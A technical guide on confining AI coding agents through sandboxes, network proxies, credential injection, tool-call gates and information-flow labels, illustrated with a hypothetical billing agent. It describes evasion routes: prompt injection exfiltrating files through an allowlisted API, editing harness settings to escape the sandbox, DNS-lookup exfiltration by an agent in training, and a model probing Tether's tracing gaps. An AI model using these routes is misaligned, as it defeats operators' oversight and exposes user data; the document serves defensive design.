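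OpenAI's design runs commands under a separate Windows account. Windows allows a write only if both that account and at least one identity on a short list have permission to write to the file. The list includes an identity that OpenAI created for this purpose, which can write only to the workspace and any other folders the user configures. It also includes the built-in group Everyone, so a folder that any user may write to would stay writable. Setting this up requires administrator rights, and changing the permissions on a workspace can be slow.

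### Mount modes and path links

Mounting a folder attaches it to the file system that a process or virtual machine can access, and each mount can have its own limits. Anthropic's Cowork offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. With a read-only mount, an agent could analyze past invoices but not alter them. The no-delete mode suits a folder where the agent should add and edit files, although an agent that can write to a file can usually also erase its contents.

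Codex sets access for individual paths, and specific rules override general ones. An operator could make the repository writable, keep its `docs` folder read-only, and block all access to files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords.

Software that checks paths has to account for symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another location. Suppose the billing repository contains a link called `shared` that points to a folder outside the repository. A check on the text of the path `repo/shared/settings` would allow the write because the path starts inside the repository, but the file would be outside. For this reason, Anthropic warns that software must resolve links before it validates a path.

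Even a correct check can fail if another process changes the link after the check but before the write. The read-only mount avoids both problems because the kernel applies the limit to the file it actually reaches when opening it.

### Configuration files inside the workspace

Some files need write protection even though they are in the repository. NVIDIA lists two mandatory controls on writes, one that blocks agents from writing outside the workspace and one that blocks them from writing to configuration files anywhere. Many coding agents load settings from the project folder, and these settings can define hooks or the commands that start MCP servers. The harness often runs those commands outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit the settings could add a command from inside the sandbox and have the harness run it outside, without writing anything outside the workspace. NVIDIA says an agent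 must not be able to make such an edit even with the user's approval, so the user has to make it by hand.

Both products protect such files from shell commands. Anthropic blocks writes to Claude Code's own settings, to shell startup files and editor settings in the workspace, and to the parts of the `.git` folder that can run code. Users can't exempt individual files. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with its own configuration folders. If `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. Codex's rule is simpler, but the agent would have to leave the sandbox to commit, because a commit writes to `.git`. Anthropic's narrower rule doesn't block commits.

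Neither list can include every file that someone might later run. OpenAI warns that other tools or users can run an agent's scripts, build steps and package hooks outside the original sandbox. The billing agent may have a good reason to edit the build script, but the developer who later runs the build has full access to the machine. If the script writes outside the repository, the agent's sandbox can't stop it. To prevent this, the company has to run the agent's code in a sandbox too, or review it first.

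### The costs of confinement

Sandboxes also block legitimate work. In Claude Code's sandbox, docker commands fail, the JavaScript test runner jest can hang if it uses its file-watching helper, and a git merge fails if it has to replace a protected file. A user can exempt a command, but it then runs with full access. Exemptions are especially risky for tools that take their instructions from files. Anthropic points out that if a user exempts `docker compose`, Claude can write the file that `docker compose` reads and then run it outside the sandbox.

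Adding a writable folder is a smaller concession, because the command stays in the sandbox. OpenAI adds a general `~/development` folder for its own use of Codex so that routine work can continue. The billing company couldn't copy that setting without weakening its rule, since the folder might hold other projects.

The sandbox may fail to start. Bubblewrap relies on a Linux feature that Ubuntu restricts by default from version 24.04 and that many containers block. When a container blocks it, OpenAI advises operators to make the container the boundary and turn off Codex's sandbox inside it. This is reasonable if the container is restrictive, but malicious code in a project can then access anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

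Virtual machines also hide activity from a company's defenders. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches a computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, and this software can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Commands in a process sandbox run as ordinary processes on the host, where security software can usually see them. A company choosing between the two has to weigh the virtual machine's separate kernel against the visibility that a process sandbox allows.

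### Enforcing the repository rule

A standard process sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent like the billing agent. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) takes this view, but argues that tests of AI hacking ability need several nested layers. A virtual machine makes more sense if the agent often runs code from strangers, because such code is more likely to attack the kernel.

With either choice, the company should make the repository writable, except for agent settings and git hooks, and everything else read-only or absent. The boundary has to contain the file-editing tools, hooks and local servers as well as the shell. The company should also turn off retries of commands outside the sandbox, keep the list of exempt commands empty, and have the agent exit if the sandbox can't start.

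The rule as written is slightly too strict for this setup because compilers and test runners need somewhere to put temporary files. Claude Code and Codex both allow writes to a temporary folder by default. Codex lets an operator deny this, but doing so may break some tools. It is more practical to give the agent a private temporary folder, delete it after each run, and change the rule to "write only inside the repository and the run's temporary folder". If the trusted components work, no output of the model can then change any other file on the machine. The rule still doesn't protect the repository itself, so the company should keep a copy somewhere the agent can't write.

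## Controlling network access and credentials

Confining the billing agent's writes does not stop it from reading the repository and sending the contents elsewhere. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that hostile code does not need to break out of a virtual machine if it can upload whatever it can read. Enforcing the rule "send no customer data outside the company" therefore depends on which network connections the agent can open and which keys and passwords it can use over them.

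### One outgoing connection

Most designs start with default deny, so the sandbox cannot reach any other machine. The operator then adds a single route, through a proxy outside the sandbox. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that runs each job in a small virtual machine with no network card. If the billing agent ran there and installed a package, the connection would go as follows:

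1. The package manager asks for a connection to the package registry. The request can leave only through a channel to the proxy on the host.
2. The proxy looks for the registry's name on the allowlist. If the name were missing, the connection would need a person's approval within two minutes.
3. The proxy translates the name into a numerical address. It refuses internal addresses, and also the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs that ask for them. No allowlist entry overrides this.
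4. A separate program called the signer checks the connection against its own policy and records the decision. If the signer doesn't answer, the connection fails.
5. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked. It passes data on only if the encrypted connection names the server that the package manager asked for.

The virtual machine cannot look up domain names itself, which prevents an agent from using lookups to communicate with outside servers. The name in a lookup can contain data, and the query may travel to a server that the domain's owner controls. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

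All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, including one for the metadata address. These are the developer's own tests of a first version, so they show that the parts work together but don't establish that the system would stop an attacker.

### Proxy settings that programs ignore

A weaker arrangement leaves the ordinary network in place and points programs to the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTP_PROXY`. Anthropic says that most tools, including curl and git, follow these variables, but the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. The variables therefore restrict only programs that follow them.

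Relying on proxy variables is safe once the direct route is gone, because a program that ignores them gets an error. The operator can remove the network interface, as Ghosh does, or use a firewall to redirect all outgoing traffic. Vercel's firewall redirects traffic on the host, so programs in the sandbox need no proxy settings, according to Tuttle, who is describing his own company's product.

For Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking all incoming and outgoing traffic by default. Its example policy lets an agent reach only a name lookup service, a gateway to its tools, and one model service. The policy identifies outside services by name because their IP addresses change.

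Claude Code's sandbox starts with no approved domains and asks the user when a command needs a new one, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The restriction therefore relies on the user's judgment. Administrators can have Claude Code block unlisted domains without asking, which makes more sense for a billing agent that runs overnight.

### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can see the server's name, which the sandboxed program supplies, but not the path or content of a request. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way by default, and Anthropic warns that code might reach an unlisted site by presenting a permitted name.

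To check more of a request, the proxy has to decrypt it, inspect it and encrypt it again, so the sandbox must trust a certificate from the proxy. The proxy also becomes a more sensitive trusted component, because it can read everything it relays. Vercel limits this exposure by decrypting only traffic to domains whose rules require it.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that decrypts requests and applies rules based on host, path and method. The operator can give a sandbox broad access during setup, then narrow it before the agent's first command. The switch takes effect only after the proxy has closed every connection from the setup phase. Otherwise, an agent could keep using a connection that the new policy forbids.

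### What blocking costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents under a strict policy that limited network access to an allowlist of 205 domains, made system folders read-only and reduced the agents' privileges. On the 82 tasks shown to be solvable under the policy, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. Across all 89 tasks, the average cost rose for every agent, by 16 to 167 percent.

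These figures cover the whole policy, but the network rule caused the most denials. Of 2,051 trials with complete records, 500 included at least one blocked connection, and those trials averaged 10.5 blocked connections each. The network rule alone made only one task impossible. In the other tasks that called for an unlisted domain, agents could have gotten an equivalent file from an allowed one.

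Some of the repeated attempts may be avoidable. The proxy in this experiment refused connections without explanation, while the one in *Avalon-M1* returns a reason with each refusal. Neither paper tests whether giving a reason reduces retries. *Avalon-M1* also has an audit mode, which logs what a policy would block without blocking it. The billing company could use this mode on ordinary work to find destinations missing from the list before enforcing it, as long as it doesn't treat every logged destination as necessary.

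### An allowlist entry as a grant of capability

In the case mentioned earlier, hidden instructions in a file led Claude, running in Cowork, to upload a user's files to an attacker through an approved domain. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which programs use to access its models, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account for which the sender has a key, and the attacker had supplied one. The proxy checked only the destination domain, so it let the files through.

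The environment enforced the rule that traffic could go only to approved domains, but the rule was too weak for its purpose. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. Keeping Anthropic's own keys away from the agent wouldn't have prevented the upload either, because the agent used someone else's.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an outsider's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

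Code that took full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the proxy inside it, but could not reach a proxy on the host. The fix therefore depends on the virtual machine's kernel as well as on the proxy.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the same messaging service can carry messages to both trusted and malicious recipients, so an operator may have to restrict which accounts an agent can contact. Some services also fetch material from other sites on request, and Ghosh warns that one of them, Go's public package service, could pass workspace data to a third party this way.

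### Keys the agent can use but not read

The billing agent needs to prove its identity to several services, usually with a key that works for anyone who has a copy. Operators often put these keys in environment variables or files, where every program the agent starts can read them. A stolen copy may keep working long after the sandbox has shut down.

Credential injection keeps the real key outside the sandbox. In Ghosh's system, the agent holds only a placeholder, a random string that is useless elsewhere. When the agent sends a request to the key's service, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in one specified header. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it can read. If the service repeats the key in its reply, the proxy removes it before the reply enters the sandbox.

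The agent cannot reveal the key because the sandbox receives replies to the agent's requests but never the key itself. If the operator swapped the key for another with the same permissions and the replies stayed the same, nothing inside the sandbox would change, so no output could reveal which key was in use, whatever the model did. This no longer holds if the key reaches the sandbox another way, such as through a file in the repository or an error message, so Ghosh's system will not start if it finds the key's value in a workspace file.

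GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar separation for its automated workflows. One trusted container holds the keys for the model service and another holds the keys for tools, while the agent runs in a third container without either set of keys. In a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), an attacker who takes over an agent can use the agent's proxy but does not get the keys.

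Two groups have tested their own versions. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 checks on a product their company sells. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded without the key appearing in the sandbox's environment variables, the file locations they tested, or requests to unrelated sites. One connection to another service failed because it was configured to send the key in the wrong part of the request, but it didn't leak the key.

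Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) compared CapSeal, a broker that holds the keys, with two ordinary setups that gave keys to the agent. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, both ordinary setups leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. This result mostly confirms that an agent cannot disclose what it doesn't have. In a second test, no request outside the permitted scope succeeded in any of the three systems, so the test gives no evidence that CapSeal's limits on use improve on the ordinary setups. CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to each web request in a local test.

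### Limiting the access that remains

An agent that can't read a key can still make any request that the proxy will sign for it. Kenney and colleagues scored the main threats out of 25 before and after adding their product. They lowered the score for finding a key in the sandbox from 20 to 4, but lowered the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the developers' judgments, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a misled agent can still use a hidden key to delete invoices if the key has permission to delete them.

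The proxy can restrict each use of a credential. CapSeal's broker limits a grant to particular methods, hosts and paths, and checks the request body against a fixed format. It also rejects login headers supplied by the agent, which would help against an outsider's key like the one in the Cowork case. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a git proxy that confirms the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before attaching the real credential.

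Limiting when and where the agent can use a credential also helps. CapSeal gives the agent a handle that expires, allows a fixed number of calls, and works only in the session that requested it. The operator can revoke the handle immediately, which stops later requests but can't recover data that has already left. A short lifetime therefore matters most when nobody is watching the agent.

Operators also need to know which agent made a request. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for running agents, gives each agent its own certificate at startup, and services use that certificate to control the agent's access. If ten agents share one employee's key, the company can't cut off one agent without also cutting off the other nine and the employee. Cowork avoids this by keeping the user's credentials on the host and giving each session a more limited token that can be revoked separately.

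Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have a separate identity or inherit its user's permissions. A separate identity is safer for the billing agent, which needs far less access than the developer who starts it. A separate identity still has to be traceable to a responsible person. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys held in hardware and a statement, signed by a person, of what the agent may do.

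### Destinations for the billing agent

To apply the customer-data rule, the company should first list the destinations the agent needs to reach, then consider everything else each one would let the agent do.

| Destination | What an unrestricted entry could also allow | Narrowest workable grant |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | File uploads to other people's accounts | Requests for model output, using only the company's key |
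| Code host | Pushes to public repositories and public comments | Reading the billing repository and pushing to one branch |
| Package registry | Publishing packages | Downloads from a company-run copy of approved packages |
| Payment provider | Refunds, customer exports and messages to customers | A few operations on a test account with invented customers |
| Production database | Reading or changing any customer's record | No direct route; approved changes go through a separate service |

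The company's copy of the package registry must not forward unknown requests to the public registry, because those requests could carry data out. Each service's key should have only the permissions the table allows, so that the service refuses a forbidden operation even if the proxy lets it through.

The model service is the hardest entry to reconcile with the rule. If another company runs the model, a customer record leaves the billing company as soon as the agent opens it, because the model has to receive the record to read it. The billing company could run a model itself or decide that its contract with the provider makes this transfer acceptable. Otherwise, it has to keep customer records away from the agent.

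### What destination filtering cannot decide

Even the narrowest grants can let customer data out. If the agent pushes a test file containing a name and street address to the permitted branch, the proxy can confirm the repository and branch, but not whether the details belong to a real customer. Ghosh says his system does not evaluate what the agent sends to an allowed host.

Limits on format and size reduce how much data can leak. If the payment provider's test account accepts 100 requests per run, each with a 200-character description, the agent could still send 20,000 characters, enough for the names and email addresses of 400 customers at 50 characters each. A filter for email addresses would catch only careless mistakes.

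Anthropic notes that when planted text misleads an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. If the agent must read real records, the company needs to label the data as well as use a proxy.

For most maintenance work, the billing company can avoid the problem by giving the agent only invented customer data. As with keys, real customer data can't leave the sandbox if it never enters. The company also has to keep it out of replies from the permitted services and out of old logs and test files in the repository. When a bug appears only on a real customer's invoice, an employee would have to reproduce it with invented details before passing it to the agent.

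## Checking each tool call before it runs

The rule "change the production database only with a person's approval" depends on what happened before a request as well as where the request goes. Two identical requests can reach the same database, one after an approval and one without. A harness can tell them apart because it holds each tool call as text before the call runs and can keep a record of earlier events. A gate is code that checks each call against a policy at that point and allows or blocks it.

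### From proposal to verdict

Suppose the billing agent has a tool called `change_database`, which takes a target database and a statement to run. The gate works roughly as follows:

```
function gate(output, history):
    call = parse(output)
    if call is unreadable or names an unknown tool:
        return refusal("not a valid call")

    verdict, reason = policy(call, history)

    if verdict is ASK:
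        verdict = ALLOW if a person approves this call, else DENY
    if verdict is HALT:
        stop the run
    if verdict is not ALLOW:
        return refusal(reason)

    result = run(call)
    add call and result to history
    return result
```

Only a clear ALLOW lets the call run, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults. The harness should also refuse the call if the policy program crashes or times out. The gate runs the parsed call, not the model's original text, because a second parser might parse it differently. The gate also keeps its history outside the model's context, so compaction can't erase a denial and the model can't invent an approval.

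A structured refusal includes the rule, the reason, and perhaps a permitted next step, such as requesting approval. The harness adds the refusal to the model's input in place of the tool's result, and the model can then propose something else.

Halting the run is harsher and can make matters worse. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) had seven models carry out multi-step procedures with artificial arithmetic tools, and scored how closely each model followed the required steps. When the gate blocked a bad call and gave a warning, scores rose for five of the seven. When the gate could end the run after repeated violations of the same rule, three models scored lower than with no gate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without a gate, 0.87 with warnings, and 0.53 when the gate could end the run. Halting can also leave a real system in an inconsistent state, for example halfway through a series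 of database changes.

The version with warnings did not enforce the constraint, because the gate let a call through if the model sent it again. Models rarely did this, but an adversary choosing the model's outputs would do it every time.

Coding agents commonly let operators build a gate with hooks. Before a tool call, the harness runs the operator's hook program, passes it the tool's name and arguments, and acts on its decision. The hook can enforce a constraint only if the agent can't edit the hook or the settings that register it, and the harness blocks the call when the hook fails. If the hook restarts for each call, it must store its history somewhere the agent can't write to. The hook must also cover every tool that could produce the forbidden effect.

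### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Gates cannot enforce some rules. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one, it can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Tether* that their monitor for agents has the same limit.

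*P* is a safety property if every run that violates it contains a step after which no continuation can satisfy *P*. The monitor can wait for the first such step and refuse it.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent answers every support ticket". A monitor can never report a violation of this rule, because the agent might still answer a ticket no matter how long it has waited. If the rule includes a deadline, the monitor can detect a missed one, but it still can't write the answer. A rule that blocks an action until a requirement is met is often more useful. For example, a gate can block merging of the billing agent's code until the tests pass.

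Schneider described enforceable rules with security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. The rule "no production write without an approval in this session" needs three states:

| Current state | A person approves | Production write | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved (start) | Approved | Violated | Unapproved |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
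| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before running a call, the gate looks up the state that the call would lead to and refuses the call if that state is Violated. Schneider's monitor would stop the program at that point, while a gate for an agent usually discards the call and leaves the automaton where it was. A short session might go like this:

| Event | State before | Verdict | State after |
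|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the invoice table | Unapproved | Allow | Unapproved |
| Agent tries to add a column in production | Unapproved | Deny | Unapproved |
| A person approves the new column | Unapproved | (no call to judge) | Approved |
| Agent adds the column in production | Approved | Allow | Approved |
| Agent deletes last year's invoices in production | Approved | Allow | Approved |

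The gate enforced the rule correctly, but the company still lost its invoices because the rule, as worded, lets one approval cover every later write in the session. The company can fix this by tying each approval to one exact statement and returning the automaton to Unapproved once the agent has used that approval. The approval must also come from a service outside the agent's control, because if the model could record an approval with one of its own tools, an adversary would approve its own writes.

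This fits the earlier definition of an enforced constraint if the state *s* includes the automaton's state. The set *G* of good states then excludes Violated, and the gate ensures that no output leads to it. The $50 budget works the same way, with the amount spent so far as the state.

### What the policy languages can express

Several groups have designed languages so that operators don't have to draw up an automaton for each rule. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, sets privileges for each tool. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Sistla and colleagues class both as stateless because they judge each call separately. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which can also express the order of calls. AgentLTL does this too, using temporal logic, a formal language for stating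 that something is true always, eventually or until something else happens.

| Language | Form of a rule | Example for the billing agent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Privileges for one tool | The database tool may use only the test database | Ignores earlier calls |
| AgentSpec | Trigger, condition, response | On a database call, if the target is production, ask a person | Cannot look up data that the tools store |
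| Agent-C | Required order, with conditions on arguments, earlier results and stored data | Before a production write, a person must have approved that exact statement | Cannot refer to results that don't exist yet |
| AgentLTL | Temporal logic with variables | Every connection the agent opens, it eventually closes | Can check "eventually" only after the run |

A customer-service example from Kamath and colleagues shows why checking only the sequence of calls isn't enough. A shop requires its agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. If the gate checked only that some identification had come first, a customer could identify himself truthfully and then read a stranger's order. The Agent-C rule therefore requires that an earlier customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer the lookup found. If the model requests the order before the lookup,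 the gate blocks the call, and the model can then ask for the customer's email address.

Agent-C checks a proposed call in four steps:

1. It looks up any stored data that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
2. It adds the call to the trace *τ*, the list of calls so far, and translates both the trace and the rules *Ψ* into logical formulas.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can be true together, tests whether *τ* and *Ψ* are compatible. They are if at least one continuation of the run would satisfy every rule.
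4. If they are compatible, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it puts an error message in the model's input.

A call runs only if the solver returns a positive answer, so a timeout blocks it. The lookup in the first step is reliable only if no other process changes the data before the call runs. On a busy production database, the service that makes the change would have to recheck the condition.

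Schneider's limit applies to Agent-C's rules about what must happen after a call. Suppose the agent must close every connection it opens. While the run continues, the solver can usually find a continuation in which the agent closes the connection later, so the gate doesn't block the call. If the model tries to finish with a connection still open, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error but can't make the model close it.

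### What a perfect score means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. They used 165 ordinary tasks and added 34 in which the customer wants something that policy forbids. Across both kinds of task, three open-weight Qwen3 models followed the policy 37.79 percent of the time with no gate, 82.27 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, went from 80.56 to 100 percent.

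The averages combine results for ordinary and hostile customers, which differed widely. With no gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93 percent of tasks with ordinary customers but only 24 percent of tasks with hostile ones. Newer models may do better without a gate, but under Agent-C, compliance doesn't depend on the model.

The 100 percent score is good evidence that the gate works but little evidence that its rules are right. Kamath and colleagues translated the benchmark's policy documents into Agent-C rules, then measured how often agents followed those same policies. A correct gate blocks every violation of its rules, so it would score 100 percent whatever the model did. They also report that no agent under Agent-C caused harm, but this follows from the same score because they count harm only when an agent has broken the policy.

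One of Agent-C's published rules omits part of the policy it translates. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text `gift_card`, without checking whether the card exists or who owns it. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, the rule would allow a refund to a stranger's card, and a test that used the rule as its standard would record no violation.

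Confirmations raise a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. If the model can call it before the customer has agreed, the gate guarantees only that the model called the tool.

The gate didn't make the models much better at the tasks themselves. Under Agent-C, the open-weight models completed between 35 and 53 percent of ordinary tasks within policy, depending on the model and the business. These rates were well above those without a gate, but a task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the policy, so preventing violations can raise the score by itself. With the largest Qwen3 model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with the gate and 333 without it.

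### Violations outside the rules

A gate can't stop a harmful action that none of its rules describe. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun et al., 2026) uses language models to save power on Android phones by adjusting 18 settings. Its rules depend on what the user is doing; for example, the system may not reduce location accuracy during navigation. Checking actions against these rules reduced the share that were violations from 17.0 percent to 0.59 percent. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to unusual combinations of settings that the rules don't cover.

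They also tested prompts meant to provoke harmful settings. Violations fell from 24.5 percent with no rules to 7.9 percent with only unconditional rules, and to 1.6 percent after they added rules for particular activities. This supports their explanation, because the checking method stayed the same while the rules covered more cases.

However, some of the remaining violations may result from mistakes in applying the rules. Feng and colleagues describe the guarantees as deterministic, but a language model compares each action with the rules. They rejected one candidate, GPT-4o-mini, because it applied rules from the wrong category. They also define a violation as a breach of their hard rules, so a correct check should have caught each one.

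### Why shell commands are harder to judge

A call to `change_database` includes its target as an argument, so the policy can check it directly. A shell command is harder to check because it is a small program. The text `python fix.py` shows almost nothing about what the script will do, and pipelines and variables can hide the effects of even short commands.

Even a transparent command can be safe one time and harmful the next. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The gate should allow the first upload and deny the second, but a check that reads only the command would treat them alike. Running the command to see what it does would reveal the difference only after the inventory had been uploaded.

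Their system, Tether, runs the command where it can discard the effects:

1. The command sees the normal files, but its changes go to a temporary layer on top of them.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds any outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates these records into a short list of actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. A policy judges the actions. It tracks which files hold sensitive data, including copies, a method that the next section explains.
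5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The proxy releases or drops each request based on what the command has done so far. Tether can't take back a request that has already been sent, even if it later rejects the command's changes to files.

System calls don't show exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a transfer but causes some false alarms.

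Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration work. In some runs, the agent also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. Another 17 involved reading confidential files, for example by searching the whole disk.

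The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block such actions. Sistla and colleagues also estimate that 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other require a judgment about content. No formal monitor can recognize a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit.

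The result may also be somewhat optimistic for new tasks, because the developers refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks. The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't try another route after a denial. In a separate test on ten tasks, a model tried to get around Tether. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions as the developers fixed gaps in the tracing. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name.

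Those gaps also limit what a proof can cover. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven of its properties, including that secret data never reaches an outside host. The proofs start from Tether's list of actions, so they don't cover a transfer that the tracing misses. They therefore assume that the tracing and translation are correct.

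The billing company can avoid most of this difficulty by keeping database access out of the shell. If the sandbox has no database credential and no route to the server, the agent can change the database only through `change_database`. The gate can then check each database change as a structured call, while the sandbox limits what shell commands can do.

### When the checker is a model

Some harnesses use a second model to decide whether each tool call may run. It reads the proposed call, often together with the user's request. This requires no formal rules, and the second model can consider whether an action makes sense for the task. But its decision is also a model output, so the constraint holds only as often as the second model is right. An adversary who controls the agent's outputs also controls much of what the second model reads.

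Sistla and colleagues ran the same recordings through an open-source implementation of the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which judges actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. With Tether's policy in its instructions, it caught 89.2 percent of the attacks, missing 37, and wrongly blocked 3.5 percent of harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes allowed connections to sites that weren't on the policy's list. Its verdict on the same run could also vary. As with soft rules, these gaps matter more when the agent can try again after a denial.

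A judge can also block too much. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a model trained to check whether agents follow a written policy. With DynaGuard as the gate, the largest Qwen3 model completed 9.6 percent of ordinary shop tasks within policy, compared with 25.5 percent without a gate.

Rules about order are especially hard for model judges. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that the judges' accuracy falls as related events get further apart and as the number of rules grows. The paper proposes having a model label each event, for instance as "the customer confirmed the payment", and using temporal logic to check whether the events happened in a permitted order. Even small labeling models used this way matched or beat leading models that judged the whole record. The order check is deterministic, but a wrong label can still produce a wrong verdict.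 The billing agent's approval rule needs no such labels because the approval and the write both reach the gate as structured records.

An operator can add a model judge without weakening the enforced rules if the judge can refuse calls that the rules allow but can't allow calls that they refuse. A mistake by the judge can then block useful work or let through a harmful call that the rules also allow, but it can't permit a production write without approval. For the billing agent, the judge would be most useful for reviewing code changes inside the repository, where a harmful edit may look like any other permitted write.

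## Tracking where data came from

Suppose the billing agent proposes to email a supplier the sentence "The total for June is $48,200." The email is harmless if the agent took the figure from a public report, but it is a leak if instructions on a web page led the agent to look up the figure in a customer's file. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a check on the call alone can't distinguish them. The harness also needs the email's provenance, a record of which earlier inputs may have influenced it.

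Information-flow control uses such records to enforce constraints. The harness labels data when it arrives, carries the labels over to whatever the agent makes from the data, and checks them before an action takes effect. The idea dates from the 1970s. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that it suits agents because what influenced an action can make it unsafe, even if the action's content looks normal.

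### Labels for trust and secrecy

Data usually carries two labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the common scheme, in which an integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). For example, a web page that anyone could have written is (U, L), and a customer record that only employees can edit is (T, H).

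When a step combines several inputs, its output gets the more restrictive value of each label. Researchers call this operation a join and write it ⊔:

(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H)

A summary that draws on both the web page and the customer record is therefore untrusted and secret. Adding inputs can make the labels stricter but never looser. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five levels of trust, from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top, and likewise gives data made from several sources the lowest of their levels.

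In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. But a language model mixes everything in its context, so an outside observer can't reliably tell which parts shaped a given output. A conservative tracker therefore handles the model as Tether handles a script, treating every output as dependent on everything the model has read.

### Working out one verdict

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE that works this way. It keeps an event graph, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an arrow to every later event it may have influenced. Operators write policies in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In simplified notation, the policy for the email case has five rules:

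```
Tainted(x)    if  UntrustedInput(x)
Tainted(x)    if  DependsOn(x, y) and Tainted(y)

HasSecret(x)  if  SensitiveInput(x)
HasSecret(x)  if  DependsOn(x, y) and HasSecret(y)

Deny(x)       if  ExternalSend(x) and Tainted(x) and HasSecret(x)
```

The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so a label spreads along any chain of dependencies, however long. In Palumbo and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarize a document from an outside vendor, and the document contains a planted instruction. Applying the rules to each event in turn gives these labels:

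| Event | What happens | Tainted | HasSecret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message sets up the agent | No | No |
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read the vendor's document | No | No |
| v3 | The tool returns the document | Yes (untrusted input) | No |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool to read an internal file | Yes (from v3) | No |
| v5 | The tool returns the file's sensitive contents | Yes (from v4) | Yes (sensitive input) |
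| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | Yes (from v3) | Yes (from v5) |

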